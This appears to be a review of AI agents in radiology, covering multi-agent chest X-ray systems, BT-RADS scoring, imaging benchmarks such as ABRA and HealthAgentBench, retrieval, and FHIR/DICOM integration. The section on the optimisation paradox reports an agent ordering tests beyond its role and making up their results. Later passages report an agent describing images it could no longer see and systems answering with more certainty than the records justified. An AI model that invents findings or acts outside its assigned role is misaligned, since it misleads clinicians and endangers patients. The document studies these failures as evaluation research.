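Erdur and colleagues tested their training-free neuroradiology agents on stored scans and used a language model to grade the answers. The review *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) nevertheless says that such agents perform usably in real clinical workflows.

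### RadAgents and tools that disagree

Imaging agents often have no good way to reconcile tools that contradict each other, a weakness that *CXRAgent* (2025) also points out. *RadAgents* (2026) describes a chest X-ray system that tries to reconcile them. It is a different system from RadAgent, the chest CT agent.

An orchestrator reads the question and activates some of five specialists, one for each item on a checklist that radiologists use: airway, breathing, circulation, diaphragm and everything else. It tells each specialist what to establish but lets it choose its own tools. The circulation agent, for instance, can outline the heart and lungs and divide the width of the heart by the width of the chest. On a standard view, a ratio above 0.5 counts as an enlarged heart. A seventh agent, the synthesizer, combines the specialists' summaries.

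When tools disagree, the synthesizer retrieves the three most similar X-rays from a collection, with notes on those patients, to use as references. In the developers' test on 38 conflicts, it resolved 26.3% when it ran on a model with 4 billion parameters, 44.7% with 8 billion and 60.5% with 30 billion. A larger orchestrator raised the share of correctly assigned tasks only from 87% to 93%. A department that can run only one large model should probably use it as the synthesizer, though even the largest synthesizer left 15 of the 38 conflicts unresolved. In a pilot test, retrieving more X-rays helped more often but also misled the system more often.

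The developers also ran single agents on the same 8-billion-parameter model, which makes it possible to separate the effect of dividing the work from the rest:

| Accuracy | ChestAgentBench | CheXbench |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 61.3% | 68.0% |
| Single agent with written workflows | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| RadAgents without retrieval | 66.9% | 71.5% |
| RadAgents | 73.6% | 74.6% |

Going from one agent with workflows to seven agents added 3.4 points on one benchmark and 0.5 on the other. Retrieval added 6.7 and 3.1 points, and a single agent could in principle use it too. A better model adds more than either change, as GPT-5.5's score on ChestAgentBench without tools showed.

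RadAgents also has a shared memory, so an agent can reuse a tool's result instead of running the tool again. This saves time, but if a tool outlines the heart incorrectly, every agent that needs the outline gets the wrong one. The synthesizer can give a faulty result less weight but can't send it back for correction.

### A writer and a reviewer

A reviewer agent can send another agent's work back. In *Enhancing LLMs for Impression Generation in Radiology Reports through a Multi-Agent System*, Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2024) present RadCouncil, in which one agent writes the impression of a chest X-ray report from the findings and another checks it. Both run on Llama 3.1 70B. A search program also gives the writer ten similar reports as examples. The reviewer gets only the findings and the draft, and the two agents can go back and forth for up to three rounds.

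Zeng and colleagues checked 100 test reports by hand for statements in the impression that didn't match the findings. Two impressions had such an error with the writer alone, and ten did with the example reports. Seven errors were findings that the input didn't mention, and six were false statements about change over time, mostly that something was "unchanged". The reviewer removed all seven invented findings but none of the false statements about change. Its written rationale was that a condition must be unchanged if the findings don't mention a change. That is wrong, because a radiologist can only call something unchanged after comparing it with an earlier scan.

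Six impressions still had errors after the review, three times as many as with the writer alone. The full system wrote more concisely and more like a radiologist. But most of the errors the reviewer caught had been introduced by the example reports, and a reviewer that sees only the findings text cannot check an earlier scan.

### Parallel readers

Another option is to have several models read the same image independently and then combine their answers. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *RadFabric*, do this for chest X-rays with eight classifiers and two models that write reports. Another component translates the highlighted image regions into anatomical terms, and a reasoning agent makes the final decision. (Chen and colleagues call the classifiers agents too, although each one simply processes the image once.)

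The reasoning agent receives probabilities, locations and short texts, and it can overlook a correct minority among them. In one published case, a classifier gave atelectasis a probability of 0.85 and several others also scored it highly. The patient had atelectasis, but the final answer was negative. The reasoning agent doesn't seem to average the scores. In two other published cases, each of its four final probabilities exactly matches one classifier's. For pneumonia on the first image, the classifiers' scores ranged from 0.17 to 0.85, and the final answer was 0.7665, the same as the eighth classifier's score. A reader would want to know why the system used that score.

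Chen and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 0.799 with OpenAI's o1 as the reasoning agent and 0.897 with a reasoning agent trained using GRPO, compared with 0.229 to 0.527 for the separate classifiers. The comparison is hard to trust because the two sets of scores probably measure different things. One classifier's accuracy on fractures is 0.096, which on a yes-or-no question would become 0.904 if every answer were reversed.

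### Scoring brain tumours from scans and notes

Agents can also divide the work by source of information. BT-RADS is a scoring scheme for MRI scans of patients who have had treatment for a glioma, a type of brain tumour. Its scores include BT-2 for a stable scan and BT-4 for a high suspicion of progression. Scoring requires details of the patient's treatment as well as the images, because steroids and the drug bevacizumab can make a tumour look better than it is, and recent radiation can make it look worse.

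*Agentic Automation of BT-RADS Scoring* (Jabal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a segmentation network measures the change in volume between two scans. An extractor agent searches the clinical notes for steroid use, bevacizumab use and the date radiation ended, and records the passage that supports each answer. A scorer agent then applies the BT-RADS flowchart, in which a change within 20% counts as stable and growth above 40% as major. An orchestrator passes data from one step to the next. Since the steps always run in this order, the system is a fixed workflow, even though its parts are called agents.

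On 492 examinations from one US centre, the system agreed with an expert neuroradiologist's score in 76.0% of cases, compared with 57.5% for the scores in the original reports. The gap partly reflects the study design. The expert applied the same published flowchart that the scorer encodes, and 33 of the original reports used labels that don't exist in the scheme. The original report was still right in 96 cases that the system got wrong.

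The system did best where the notes matter most, with a sensitivity of 87.5% to 100% for the three categories that depend on medication or radiation dates. For the categories that depend on volume cut-offs, sensitivity was 57% to 75%, and the system missed 23 of the 75 cases of BT-4. Jabal and colleagues traced the 118 errors to four causes:

- 52 had a volume change close to a cut-off.
- 34 involved a wrong fact from the notes, which the scorer accepted.
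- 18 came from limits of the rules.
- 14 were cases where the expert's own score was uncertain.

Perfect extraction would have made only about 12 more cases correct, raising accuracy to 78.5%, because many of the 34 were also close to a cut-off. The scorer also receives only total volumes, so a small new tumour that barely changes the total can count as stable disease. The study didn't compare the system with a single-agent version, so it can't show whether dividing the work among agents helped.

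### Why the best components made a worse system

In *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems*, Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues (2025) tested whether choosing the best model for each job produces the best system. They used the records of 2,400 emergency patients with one of four abdominal diseases, such as appendicitis. One agent requested examinations, laboratory tests and imaging reports, a second classified the laboratory values as high, normal or low, and a third ranked the possible diagnoses.

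The researchers first ran eight models on half of the cases, with each model requesting tests, interpreting values and making the diagnosis. GPT-4o was best at requesting tests, GPT-4.1 at interpreting values and Gemini 2.0 Flash at diagnosis. On the other half of the cases, a system that gave each of these models its best role diagnosed 67.7% of patients correctly, compared with 75.6% for the best single agent and 77.4% for the best multi-agent system. In the best multi-agent system, Gemini requested the tests and GPT-4o made the diagnosis.

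The problems began with the score used to choose the first agent. It divided the share of guideline-recommended test categories a model covered by the number of tests the model ordered, which rewards ordering few tests. In 84 of 1,190 cases, GPT-4o stopped before it had essential information, often imaging in patients with pancreatitis. Gemini then tried to order tests itself in 165 cases, which its role didn't allow, and made up the results. The best system did this in five cases.

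Missing information can't explain all 165, since it affected only 84 cases. Bedi and colleagues also blame the unfamiliar form of the information. Another likely reason is that Gemini was chosen for how well it did working alone, when it could order whatever it needed. A model's score on a task therefore depends partly on which agent handles the step before it. Newer models may invent fewer results, but a hospital that buys its detector, report writer and follow-up agent separately would still have to test them together.

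Across the 34 systems in the study, multi-agent designs beat single agents on diagnosis in 52.9% of pairwise comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance.

### When agreement between agents counts as evidence

A common argument for using several agents is that they check each other. Salehi and colleagues describe the handover from one agent to the next as a checkpoint that keeps errors from spreading. This works less well if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

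Suppose three agents each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of cases, and all three are wrong in 0.8%. Now suppose that all three use the same lung outline, and that errors in it make them all answer wrongly on 10% of scans, which accounts for half of each agent's errors. The majority is then wrong in about 13% of cases, which is still better than one agent. But all three are wrong in about 10%, more than twelve times as often as before. A radiologist who checks less carefully when the agents are unanimous could therefore miss many more errors than if the agents' errors were independent.

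Using different models has limited benefit because their errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models have more similar errors. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. In a test outside medicine, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select that answer. Discussion between models may not fix this either. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a model adopts another system's error more readily when it resembles the errors the model itself tends to make.

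Agents can be given different jobs and different material. In *CogRad* (2026), a verifier checks each sentence of a drafted X-ray report against the image, and the system rewrites the report if it lacks enough support. RadCouncil's reviewer, by contrast, had only text. There is also some evidence that separate roles help. *Multi-Agent Medical Decision Consensus Matrix System* (2025) describes seven agents that imitate a cancer team's meeting, with an accuracy of 87.5%. Accuracy fell to 82.7% without specialised roles, 84.3% without retrieval of medical evidence, and 84.5% with simple voting.

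The single-agent version scored 80.2%, but it took 18 seconds per case, while the full system took 45. A fair test would let the single agent use the extra time. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) reports a similar test on questions that take several steps of reasoning. Single agents did as well as multi-agent systems or better when both could use the same number of reasoning tokens (the fragments of text a model generates while working out an answer).

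Their explanation is a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. If Y is the correct answer, X everything the first agent received and M its message to the second, then

I(Y; M) ≤ I(Y; X)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. A message can preserve information about the answer or lose it, but can't add any. This assumes that a single agent makes full use of its input. Tran and Kiela expect several agents to become competitive when it doesn't, as may happen with a patient's long record. The inequality also no longer settles the matter if the second agent can look at the scan again or fetch an earlier one, because it then has more to go on than M.

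Nobody has yet run an equally strict comparison on radiology tasks. Erdur and colleagues come closest, since they report what each run cost. Their handoffs were slightly cheaper than the single agent, by at most two and a half cents per run, for about the same accuracy.

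## How agents read images

Sending an agent back to the scan helps only if the agent or one of its tools can read it. General models are now good at describing photographs, charts and printed pages, but scans are harder for them.

### Why a scan is harder than a photograph

A chest CT is a stack of several hundred slices, but most general models accept only flat images. So either the agent picks slices to look at, or other software compresses the whole stack into a form a language model can use. Ye and colleagues argue that selected slices can be enough when they contain the decisive evidence. Assessing the full extent of a tumour, or its position relative to nearby vessels, requires the whole volume.

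A CT pixel can take a wider range of values than a screen can usefully display. CT measures density in Hounsfield units, with air at about −1,000, water at 0 and dense bone at 1,000 or more, whereas an ordinary greyscale image has 256 shades. Radiologists therefore choose a "window", a range of values set by its centre and width. The software spreads this range over the available shades and shows everything below it as black and everything above it as white. A lung window with a centre of −600 and a width of 1,500 runs from −1,350 to 150. In that window, a liver tumour might differ from the surrounding liver by 30 units, or only about five shades. With a width of 400, which suits soft tissue, the same difference is about 19 shades. A model that receives the slice in the wrong window may therefore get almost no visible sign of the tumour.

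Many important findings are small. If the pixels are 0.7 mm wide and the slices 1.25 mm apart, the 7 mm nodule from the lung-screening example is about ten pixels across. It covers 0.03% of a 512 × 512 pixel slice and appears on five or six slices.

An examination may also have several series, which are separate sets of images of the same body part. A breast MRI typically includes one series taken before contrast dye is injected and several taken after. A tumour often stands out because it brightens after the injection, which is visible only when the series are compared. Comparing a scan with an earlier one is also difficult, because slice 140 of this year's CT rarely shows the same part of the lung as slice 140 of last year's.

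### Looking at slices or calling a specialist program

An agent can look at slices itself. It requests a slice in a suitable window, describes the image and requests another. The same model can in principle look for anything, from a nodule to a misplaced tube.

The agent can instead call a specialist program trained for one job. The program processes the scan and returns text and numbers, such as "solid nodule, right upper lobe, 7 mm, probability 0.91". The language model works from this result without receiving the image. Many agents use both methods, as RadAgent does with its classifier, segmentation tools and slice-reading model.

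The oncology agent that raised GPT-4's accuracy from 30% to 87% is an early example of the specialist route. In *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making*, Ferber and colleagues (2025) connected GPT-4 to programs that predict genetic features of a tumour from microscope slides, a segmentation program for scans, and search tools for the medical literature and a database of cancer mutations. On 20 simulated patient cases, the agent used appropriate tools 87.5% of the time and reached correct conclusions in 91.0% of cases. It cited guidelines accurately 75.5% of the time.

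*Agentic systems in computational pathology* reports that GPT-4 supplied 30% of the expected answers without its tools and 87% with them. Much of that gain probably came from information that GPT-4 otherwise lacked, such as a tumour's mutations, so the result doesn't establish how well GPT-4 reads a scan, with or without tools. The review describes the test as evidence of technical feasibility, not clinical effectiveness.

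### ABRA: the same task with and without a detector

*ABRA* (Maksudov, Curran and colleagues, 2026) compared the two routes inside a working radiology viewer. The benchmark, released in May 2026, connects an agent to OHIF, an open-source viewer, and to Orthanc, an open-source image server that replaces the PACS. The agent starts with an instruction and a text description of the viewer's settings, and has to request everything else, including the pixels. Its 21 tools let it look up scan details, move to a slice, change the window, fetch a slice as an image, draw a shape on it and submit a report.

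A program generated the 655 tasks from three public collections of chest CT and breast MRI scans. Easy tasks include moving to a given slice and finding the date of a study. Harder ones include marking a lung nodule, locating a new lesion on a follow-up CT, and completing a breast MRI report in BI-RADS, the American College of Radiology's reporting scheme for breast imaging.

Nodule marking and breast reporting each have two versions. In one, the agent can fetch images but has no detector. In the other, a simulated detector supplies the findings and the agent can't fetch images.

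Each attempt receives a score S between 0 and 1:

S = 0.20 × P + 0.30 × E + 0.50 × O

- Planning (P) is the F1 score between the agent's tool calls and a reference list, ignoring their order. Each call beyond the list's length costs 0.05, up to 0.30.
- Execution (E) is a weighted sum: 0.40 for the share of calls that succeeded, 0.20 for the quality of the requests, 0.25 for finishing in few turns and 0.15 for recovering from errors.
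- Outcome (O) measures whether the result was right, with a different rule for each type of task.

The outcome measure for nodule marking is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the agent's mark and the reference outline, divided by the total area the two cover. Maksudov and colleagues adjust it so that a well-placed circle is not penalized for not being an exact outline.

They ran ten models, the newest from April 2026. The outcome scores on the paired tasks were:

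| Outcome score | Marking, with detector | Marking, from pixels | Breast report, with detector | Breast report, from pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 0.96 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.90 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
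| Ministral 3 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.88 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.06 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Execution scores stayed near the maximum when the models marked nodules from pixels, at 0.89 or higher for every model. The models could operate the viewer but put the mark in the wrong place. This failure is hard to see in the combined score because orderly tool calls earn up to half of the total. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged a combined score of 0.45 on this task with an outcome score of only 0.02.

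The marking tasks were also easier than a real search. The instruction gave the slice or range of slices showing the nodule and recommended a lung window, so the agent mainly had to find the nodule within a slice. All ten models scored near zero on the harder task of finding a new lesion somewhere on a follow-up CT.

The scoring rule somewhat exaggerates the failure. For a nodule ten pixels across, a circle of the right size that is five pixels off scores about 0.24, and one that is ten pixels off scores zero, although it misses by only 2% of the image's width. A radiologist shown that mark would probably still notice the nodule. A near-zero average therefore doesn't show whether a model failed to detect the nodule or detected it and placed the mark badly. Maksudov and colleagues attribute the failures to perception, and this measure makes it hard to be more specific.

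The comparison favors the detector because the simulated detector returns the right answer, with an outline in the coordinates that the drawing tool accepts, so the agent mostly has to copy it. Even then, some of the smaller models altered the outline. A real detector misses nodules and marks vessels by mistake, so 0.69 to 1.00 is closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. ABRA also doesn't test agents that have both the detector and the images, as most working agents do, so it can't show whether a model would notice a detector's mistake.

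Other limits affect particular scores:

- Each model attempted each task once, and the marking tasks rest on 22 nodules in nine patients.
- The reference lists for planning came from task templates rather than from radiologists at work. An agent that looks at more slices than the template includes loses points.
- An agent can score well on breast reports by guessing. The patients all come from a breast cancer collection, so "one enhancing, suspicious lesion" is often partly right, and the scoring gives partial credit for a category that is one step off.

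The gap in marking is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it. Maksudov and colleagues conclude that, for now, a specialist program should supply the findings and the language model should handle the surrounding work. Results on MedCTA, another benchmark, suggest that agents fail at a different point (see "How errors pass from step to step, and how reliability is measured").

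### Newer models on whole scans

ABRA's models are now old. Liu, Zhang and colleagues published *HealthAgentBench*, a suite of 75 healthcare tasks, in June 2026 and later reran it with newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Thirty of the tasks involve radiology. The agent works at a command line and can write its own programs to open a scan, change the contrast and crop regions. It has general image-processing software but no internet access and no trained detector.

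Each chest X-ray task starts with a real report to which the developers have added mistakes, such as the wrong side or severity. The agent has to correct the report using the images and any earlier studies. It passes if at least three of five checks by a language model find no clinically significant error. In each CT task, the agent receives one scan of 200 to 700 slices and a list of findings, and must correctly mark every finding as present or absent. Each knee MRI task covers three patients, with two questions per patient about torn ligaments and menisci (the cartilage pads in the knee). The agent must answer all six correctly.

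| Tasks passed, out of 10 | X-ray report correction | Chest CT | Knee MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |

The all-or-nothing rule may make the models look worse than they are. If a model answers each knee question correctly 76% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all six right in about 20% of tasks. Opus 5.5 failed one task because of a single wrong answer. With ten tasks per category and one attempt at each, the results are also imprecise. Three passes out of ten are compatible with a true pass rate from about 11% to 60%, so the newer models' lead on CT could be chance.

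It's still a poor result for unsupervised reading, because one wrong finding in a report can mislead the doctor who receives it. Liu and colleagues describe agents that displayed the lungs correctly but then reported subtle emphysema or small nodules as absent. Other agents reported enlarged hearts that weren't in the reference. In one knee task, the system had dropped earlier images from Sonnet 5.5's working context, and the agent acknowledged describing images it could no longer see. It reopened them but still failed. Liu and colleagues therefore don't attribute all the failures to poor visual perception.

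Longer, more expensive runs didn't reliably produce better results. Opus 5.5 averaged 34 minutes and $14.57 per knee task, while GPT-6 Astra averaged 7.5 minutes and $2.43, and each passed two of the tasks.

Image size alone can't be the problem either. In the same benchmark, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 passed nine of ten tasks that involved finding tumour tissue on microscope slides of around 100,000 by 100,000 pixels. The pass mark on that test is easier to meet, and an agent can find suspicious areas at low magnification before zooming in. On a CT, by contrast, a small nodule may look like a vessel on any one slice and become recognisable only when the reader scrolls through the slices around it.

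### How far the newest general models change the picture

General models have improved quickly at diagnosing selected images. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) introduced a set of 50 difficult cases on which board-certified radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. Two months later, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Singh, 2025) reported 51% for Google's new model. RadLE's developers have since released a version with 200 cases that also scores whether a reader's confidence is justified. On this version, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 points and the best of 16 models scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Radiologists remain ahead on both versions, but the scales are too different to tell from these scores how much of the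 gap has closed.

In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) had experts grade seven leading systems on 32 real cases in October 2026. They conclude that the models stop reading an image at the first finding. Radiologists also make this mistake, which they call satisfaction of search. The researchers chose cases with features known to mislead, so their failure rates don't apply to ordinary work.

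Before comparing two scans, an agent needs to be able to tell whether software has lined them up correctly. *Medical Image Alignment Assessment as a Test of Generalist Visual Reasoning* (October 2026) tests this skill on pairs of images of the same patient. GPT-6 Astra did best in seven of eight settings, and Claude Fable 5.1 was also strong. Most models did better with a semi-transparent overlay than with the outline of one image drawn on the other. With outlines and no worked examples, even GPT-6 Astra reliably detected only large misalignments.

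The evidence on Google's Gemini 4 comes from outside radiology. *MarrBench* (2026), a November test of agents on classic vision tasks such as tracing and grouping objects, gives Gemini 4 Argon 65.2 points, against 60.2 each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, though the margins of error overlap widely. Gemini averaged 73.8 on computer-generated images but 40.8 on real ones, so its strong overall score is weak evidence of how it would handle a noisy CT.

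These results weaken the case for specialist programs when a question concerns a few well-chosen images. For example, MedRAX's tools barely helped GPT-5.5 on chest X-ray questions. They weaken it much less for small findings in a whole CT or MRI scan, where the October models still failed most tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are newer than the versions tested and may do better. A hospital that wants to rely on one of them should test it on whole scans, because a high score on selected images doesn't measure how well the model finds abnormalities in a full scan.

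### Rad-VL-JEPA: an image model that answers questions

If general models have trouble with three-dimensional scans, developers can build a specialized model that is easier to query. Wang and colleagues built one for their CT agent, which starts from another patient's report and corrects it. The model, Rad-VL-JEPA, answers questions about findings, locations and changes over time without generating text.

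An existing CT encoder first turns the scan into 1,024 lists of numbers, and a trained component compresses these to 64. The model combines them with the question and produces a single list of numbers, f(x, q), where x is the scan and q the question. A separate text model has already converted each possible answer a into a list e(a) of the same length. The score for an answer is

score(a) = f(x, q) · e(a)

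Both lists have length 1 as vectors, so the score measures how closely their directions match. For a question about location, the program returns the highest-scoring answer, such as "left lower lobe", from a prepared bank. For a yes-or-no question, it subtracts the score for "no" from the score for "yes" and compares the difference with a threshold for that finding.

Training on answers in this form means the model doesn't have to learn every way of phrasing "left lower lobe". Wang and colleagues compared it with a text-generating model that used the same CT encoder and training data. Rad-VL-JEPA cost about 70% less to train and answered batches of questions 5.3 times as fast once the software had processed the scan. Developers can also test each kind of answer separately:

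| Task | Rad-VL-JEPA | Best other model listed |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting 18 findings (AUROC) | 85.9% | 79.8% |
| Describing findings (score from a language-model judge) | 67.7% | 54.3% |
| Classifying change over time (accuracy) | 80.9% | 79.7% |
| Finding the scan that matches a report (in the top five) | 16.3% | 15.0% |

AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen scan with the finding higher than one without it, so guessing would give 50%.

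In one published case, the borrowed report placed consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material) in the right middle lobe. The agent queried the image model for the location of the current patient's consolidation. The image model returned a segment of the left lower lobe, which matched the radiologist's report, and the editing model added that location to the draft.

The finished reports are still far from reliable, with an average precision of 53% and recall of 56% across the findings. The training and test scans came from the same collection at a single centre, so results elsewhere may be worse.

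Rad-VL-JEPA can only return answers from its bank, which limits what the agent can learn. To assess change over time, it receives the current scan and a list of which findings were present before, then chooses among new, resolved, persistent and no abnormality. The nodule that grew from 5 to 7 mm would count as persistent, so the agent would need another tool to measure the growth that changed the patient's follow-up.

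### Blind spots that an agent inherits

Every specialist program has gaps of this kind, and they also limit any agent that relies on it. *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy* (Buchner, Osuala and colleagues, 2026) lists the main limits of segmentation programs that an agent might call. TotalSegmentator outlines 104 anatomical structures accurately, but it works only on CT and doesn't outline the tumours that radiotherapy targets. MedSAM, the segmentation program in Ferber and colleagues' agent, works slice by slice and needs a box around the target on each slice, so something else has to find the lesion first. Radformer outlines tumours, but its developers used data from one institution and didn't test it elsewhere.

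An agent can easily mistake a missing label for a normal result. The classifier in RadAgent covers 18 findings, and rib fractures aren't among them. If an agent assumes that any abnormality the classifier doesn't return is absent, it will write that the ribs are normal when no tool has checked them. A tool's output should therefore distinguish findings the tool looked for and didn't find from those it can't assess.

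The agent may also call a program on the wrong kind of scan. The same classifier was trained on CT scans without contrast dye. Given a scan with dye, which makes the vessels much brighter, it would probably still return a probability for each finding, without warning that the input was unfamiliar. The agent in the earlier example made the same type of error when it ran skull-stripping on a brain scan without a skull. ABRA's scoring penalises an agent for choosing a CT window for an MRI, but this reduces only part of the execution score.

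Differences between groups of patients are harder to detect because the scan looks normal. Suppose a program finds 90% of effusions and correctly clears 90% of patients without one. In a hospital ward where half of the patients have an effusion, 90% of its positive results are right. In a screening programme where 5% have one, only about 32% of its positive results are right. The agent receives the same "positive" result in both places. Rad-VL-JEPA's thresholds have this weakness too, since Wang and colleagues set them to maximise F1 on training scans from one centre.

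Ordinary software can prevent some of these errors before a tool runs. Medical image files record the type of scan, the slice thickness and usually the body part, so a fixed rule can stop an MRI from being sent to a CT program. But those fields are sometimes missing or wrong, and they don't show whether the tool's developers tested it on similar patients. The general model can also check the result. It may well detect that a program has outlined the spleen instead of the liver, but general models also tend to miss the kind of nodule that a detector misses.

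## Connecting an agent to hospital systems

A rule that stops an MRI from reaching a CT program usually runs in the software between the language model and the hospital's systems. That software also carries every search, draft and booking the agent requests.

### One draft report, message by message

Bluethgen and colleagues sketch an agent that drafts a chest X-ray report while the radiologist looks at the images. It relies on four standards:

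- DICOMweb lets software search for and fetch medical images with ordinary web requests. It extends DICOM, the standard format for those images.
- FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) does a similar job for clinical data, which it divides into "resources" such as a patient, an observation or a diagnostic report.
- FHIRcast tells other programs what the radiologist is doing, for instance that a study is now open.
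- The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which comes from Anthropic and isn't specific to medicine, sets a common format for describing tools and calling them.

The messages run roughly as follows:

1. The radiologist opens the X-ray. The viewer reports this to a FHIRcast hub, which sends an event with the patient's and the study's identifiers to every program that has subscribed, including the agent.
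2. The agent calls a search tool on an MCP server, a small program in front of the PACS. The server turns the call into a DICOMweb search, and the PACS returns a list of the patient's earlier chest X-rays.
3. The agent picks one, and the server fetches it with a second DICOMweb request.
4. Another MCP server runs an image model on both X-rays and returns its findings.
5. A third fetches the department's report template from a database, and the agent fills it in.
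6. A fourth converts the draft to FHIR and sends it to the RIS, where the radiologist edits and signs it.

The agent has little to decide here apart from which earlier X-ray to use, so this design is close to a fixed workflow.

FHIR has separate resources for reports, for individual findings and measurements, and for references to images. *Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026), a design proposal, notes that the same measurement may therefore exist in both a DICOM structured report and a FHIR observation. Both copies need the same value, unit, location and review status. Otherwise, a 7 mm nodule could be marked as reviewed in one system and as a draft in the other.

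A worse mix-up can happen when the radiologist opens another patient's scan while the agent is still working. If the agent files its draft under whichever study is open when it finishes, the first patient's findings end up in the second patient's report. The connecting software should keep the identifiers from the first event and reject any draft that doesn't match them.

MCP saves developers from writing new code for each manufacturer's system, though Bluethgen and colleagues call such protocols early and fragmented. A common format for requests doesn't determine who may make them, so a companion standard, SMART on FHIR, gives each program a token that states what it may access. Hospitals have to set this up themselves. *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale* (2026) reports that FHIR prescribes no security features and that the older HL7 version 2 messaging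 standard lacks them.

### Looking up guidelines and patient history

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a trusted source and adds what it finds to the model's input. *RadioRAG* (Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues, 2024) tested this method on 104 radiology questions, 80 from published cases and 24 written by a radiologist. The models received descriptions of the images but not the images themselves.

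For each question, GPT-3.5-turbo picked up to five key phrases, and the program searched Radiopaedia, an online radiology reference, for each one. It cut the articles into overlapping passages of 1,000 tokens and converted the passages and the question into lists of numbers. It then gave the model the three passages whose numbers best matched the question's, along with an instruction to say when it didn't know the answer.

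On the 80 published cases, retrieval raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 66% to 74% and Mixtral's from 65% to 76%. GPT-4 went from 78% to 79%, a gain of one question, and Mistral-7B didn't improve. The gain of "up to 54%" that Bluethgen and colleagues quote is relative, and it must come from the 24 other questions, since no model had a relative gain of more than about 17% on the published cases.

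RadioRAG searches once and always in the same way. In *Agentic large language models improve retrieval-based radiology question answering*, Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025) let the system refine its searches. They turned the same 104 questions into multiple choice. A supervisor model gave each answer option to a separate research module, which searched Radiopaedia repeatedly and wrote up the evidence for and against that option. The model under test then received this write-up and chose an answer.

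| Accuracy on 104 questions | No retrieval | One search | Repeated searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 25 models | 67% | 69% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7B | 55% | 59% | 71% |
| Mistral Large | 72% | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 80% | 86% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 79% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 80% | 88% |

Wind and colleagues conclude that very large models gain less than 2%. That fits DeepSeek-R1 but not DeepSeek-V3, which is the same size and gained ten points. With 104 questions, most differences between individual models are too uncertain to interpret.

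A radiologist judged that the searches had found relevant material, with nothing wrong or off-topic in it, for only 48 of the 104 questions. On those 48, average accuracy rose from 68% to 81%. The published hallucination rate of 9.4% is the share of all 104 questions that models answered incorrectly despite having relevant material. As a share of the 48, it is about one in five. Models also answered 37% of all the questions correctly without relevant material, so a correct answer with a citation doesn't show that the model used the cited source.

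Both studies cover general knowledge, but an agent that drafts a report also needs the patient's history. The evidence on agents that use patient records comes mostly from outside radiology. *FHIR-AgentBench* (2025) has 2,931 questions from clinicians about hospital records, and scores whether the agent fetched the right records separately from whether it answered correctly. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) reports 77% correct answers for a specially trained agent, which its developers consider well below the standard for use without human checks. One precaution is to show the source documents with each answer. In RSNA's conference session *Agentic AI in Radiology* (2025), a Mayo Clinic speaker described an in-house system that does this when answering questions about patients' records.

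### Missing, outdated and misfiled records

An empty search result for a chest CT can mean that the patient never had one, had one elsewhere, or had one that the search missed. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues told an agent to order a new blood test if the last result was more than a year old. When a patient had no previous result, the agent sometimes ordered the test and sometimes didn't. Both readings of the instruction are defensible, so somebody has to specify what the agent should do when there is no result. In another task, the agent had to stop certain drugs but missed an order for one of them because the record named the drug only in free text, without a code.

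Agents also tend to answer when they should decline. *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and Xue, 2026) tested 16 systems on 750 patient cases, and all 16 gave a definite answer more often than the patient records justified. The best system was right in 76.1% of cases. Scores fell by 4.8 to 14.8 points when Scale Labs, the company behind the test, counted only correct answers that came from a sound investigation.

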